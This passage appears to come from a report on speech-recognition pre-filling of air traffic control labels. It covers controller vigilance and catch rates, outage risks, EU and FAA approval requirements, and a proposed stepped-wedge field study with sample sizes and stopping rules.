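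Zhou and colleagues' study of dictated medical notes shows that checking can be weak in everyday work. But they did not compare earlier and later periods, so the study cannot show whether the physicians had once been more careful.

Attention can also decline within a single session. In an experiment that Ohneiser describes, fourteen Italian controllers mainly monitored highly automated approach traffic. A vigilance score based on their brain activity fell by almost 50% in 40 minutes, but by only 21% when the system responded to low vigilance by giving tasks back to the controllers and guiding their attention. Controllers with pre-filling have far more to do than these participants, so their vigilance would probably fall less. The result still supports giving them regular periods of manual entry, which would also keep them in practice.

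A decline in the share of failures that controllers catch matters more when the software fails more often. At the Vienna failure rate, controllers needed to catch 6% of failures to match the manual error rate of 7.0%. They would need to catch 30% if the live failure rate were 10%.

### When recognition fails in heavy traffic

Controllers who rarely use the menus may become slower with them, but losing the habit of entering each clearance could matter more. In the Vienna trial, controllers apparently failed to enter 38% of the clearances that the software left out, compared with 6% of entries missing when they worked by mouse. Loss of skill cannot explain the difference, because they used both methods in the same trial. They seem to have stopped treating entry as their own task almost at once.

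If recognition stopped for 15 minutes in an hour with 450 clearances, the Vienna average, controllers would have to enter about 112 clearances manually. At the manual error rate of 7.0%, eight would be wrong or missing. If controllers forgot 38%, 43 would be missing. The estimate of 43 is pessimistic, because controllers who know that the software is down will try to enter everything.

Even at 38%, recognition would have to be unavailable about 11% of the time to cancel its average benefit over manual entry. But an outage could still be dangerous, because the missing entries come all at once, possibly when traffic is heaviest and colleagues most need accurate labels.

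A partial failure is harder to notice. The wrong audio setting in the March 2024 trials with simulation pilots raised the callsign error rate to 10.0%, compared with 2.3% in April. The command error rate was slightly lower in March, at 3.2% compared with 3.7%, because the software output nothing for many more commands. A centre that monitored only wrong commands would have missed the fault, so centres should also monitor callsign errors and sudden increases in transmissions that produce no command.

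### What approval requires

Regulation (EU) 2017/373 governs changes to air traffic control systems in the European Union. A provider has to notify its supervisory authority and complete a safety assessment before it puts a change into service. The assessment covers equipment, people and procedures, including how they will work during the transition and when equipment is degraded. To show that the system will be at least as safe as before, the provider has to set measurable safety criteria and specify how it will monitor them in service.

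The regulation allows the criteria to be based on accident rates or on other measures related to safety risk. A provider could therefore use the residual error rate if it can show how label errors relate to risk. It would also need its own manual error rate for comparison. The Vienna figure of 7.0% is a poor substitute because it depends on that trial's display and entry rules.

Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues assessed the design for sectors of medium complexity, and they say the assessment must continue with operational data once the system is in service. European rules adopted in 2023 also require the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to certify equipment that controllers use to keep aircraft apart. These rules would probably cover a radar display with built-in pre-filling.

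EASA's separate guidance on AI defines Level 1 as systems that assist a person and Level 2 as teams of people and machines. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues place speech recognition at Level 2A, in which a person and an AI system cooperate. The person directs the software's tasks and can override it. The assessment did not explicitly examine whether the AI is trustworthy, so a provider would still have to do that. In November 2025, EASA proposed more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.

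Pre-filling fits Level 2A well, because the controller decides on the clearance and the software enters it. It is easy to give controllers a way to override the software but much harder to show that they use it when they should, especially if the system treats silence as acceptance. Approving pre-filling only because controllers can intervene would therefore overlook its main weakness.

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs most air traffic control and oversees its safety. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety recommends introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses to gain experience. The roadmap also distinguishes software that stays fixed after training from software that keeps learning in service. These general principles do not settle how the FAA would classify pre-filling. Midwest ATC's plan to search transcripts after the event fits the gradual approach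 better than automatic entry in live labels would.

The FAA is also overhauling its air traffic control system. *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (Rose, 2026) covers public anxiety about a new AI tool that the company Air Space Intelligence is building for it. Approval of that tool would not by itself show that controllers can reliably check pre-filled entries.

### A field study that would answer the question

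A centre could first run the software for several months without showing its output to controllers, who would enter values by hand as usual. Researchers would learn how often the software fails for each speaker and how many errors controllers normally make. They would count an entry as missing only if the centre's rules required it.

Teams of controllers would then start using pre-filling in random order, perhaps two months apart. In this stepped-wedge design, some controllers would still be making entries by hand until the last team started, so researchers could separate the effect of pre-filling from changes in traffic or season. Controllers who share a sector should be in the same team, because one may correct the other's entries.

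Each week, a program would select random transmissions from both methods. Two people would transcribe each one independently, without knowing which method the controller had used, and a third would settle any differences. Researchers would compare the spoken commands with what the label showed 30 seconds later. They would also need a log of the software's original output and of whether the controller changed it, accepted it or did nothing. Automatic transcripts could help find the right recordings, but researchers should not use them to judge correctness, because similar speech recognisers may make the same mistakes.

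The number of commands to check depends on the kind of error. In Vienna, the residual error rate, excluding headings and transitions, was 4.6% by mouse and 2.9% with pre-filling. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference at the 5% significance level, researchers would need about 2,000 commands for each method if errors were independent. Errors by the same controller tend to be similar, so 6,000 would be safer, which is only about 13 hours of traffic at the Vienna rate.

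Detecting changes in rare errors takes much larger samples. Controllers working by mouse in Vienna had added altitude values in about 0.6% of altitude commands. Detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 4,100 altitude commands for each method, or 12,000 with the same allowance for similar errors. Researchers should therefore sample altitudes more heavily than other commands. They could also compare every label with the altitude selected in the cockpit to find suspicious cases. Accidents are too rare to use as a measure, even in a study of several years.

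To study habituation, researchers would estimate the catch rate in the first month, after six months and after a year. Detecting a fall from 50% to 40% would take about 385 software failures in each period, or about 5,000 commands at the Vienna failure rate, and more if errors by the same controller are similar. The software should stay the same throughout, because a change in its typical errors could look like a change in the controllers.

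Researchers can plant wrong values in labels during simulator training, but should not do so in live labels. The errors should be plausible, such as a neighbouring flight level or a value meant for a similar callsign. Some altitudes should also be missing. These failures should be no more frequent than real ones, because controllers who meet many errors will check more carefully. The results should not affect anyone's licence or pay, because that would also make controllers check more carefully.

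Controllers experienced with pre-filling and controllers who have not yet started using it should both take a training session in which speech recognition suddenly fails in heavy traffic. If the experienced users left out more entries, a likely cause would be lack of practice at entering data by hand.

The centre would need to agree on a stopping rule before the study began. For example:

- It suspends pre-filling everywhere if a wrong or missing entry contributes to a loss of separation, until investigators understand the cause.
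- It suspends pre-filling for a team if altitude errors are clearly more common than with manual entry.
- It switches pre-filling off for any controller for whom the software repeatedly fails on more than 15% of commands.

Frequent checks can trigger the second rule by chance. Twelve independent monthly checks at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm even if pre-filling makes no difference. A threshold of about 0.4% for each check would reduce that chance to 5%, but real problems would then continue for longer. It is better to accept some false alarms and require stronger evidence before declaring pre-filling safer, provided controllers have kept in practice with manual entry. The centre should also leave its traffic limits unchanged during the study, in case it has to suspend pre-filling.
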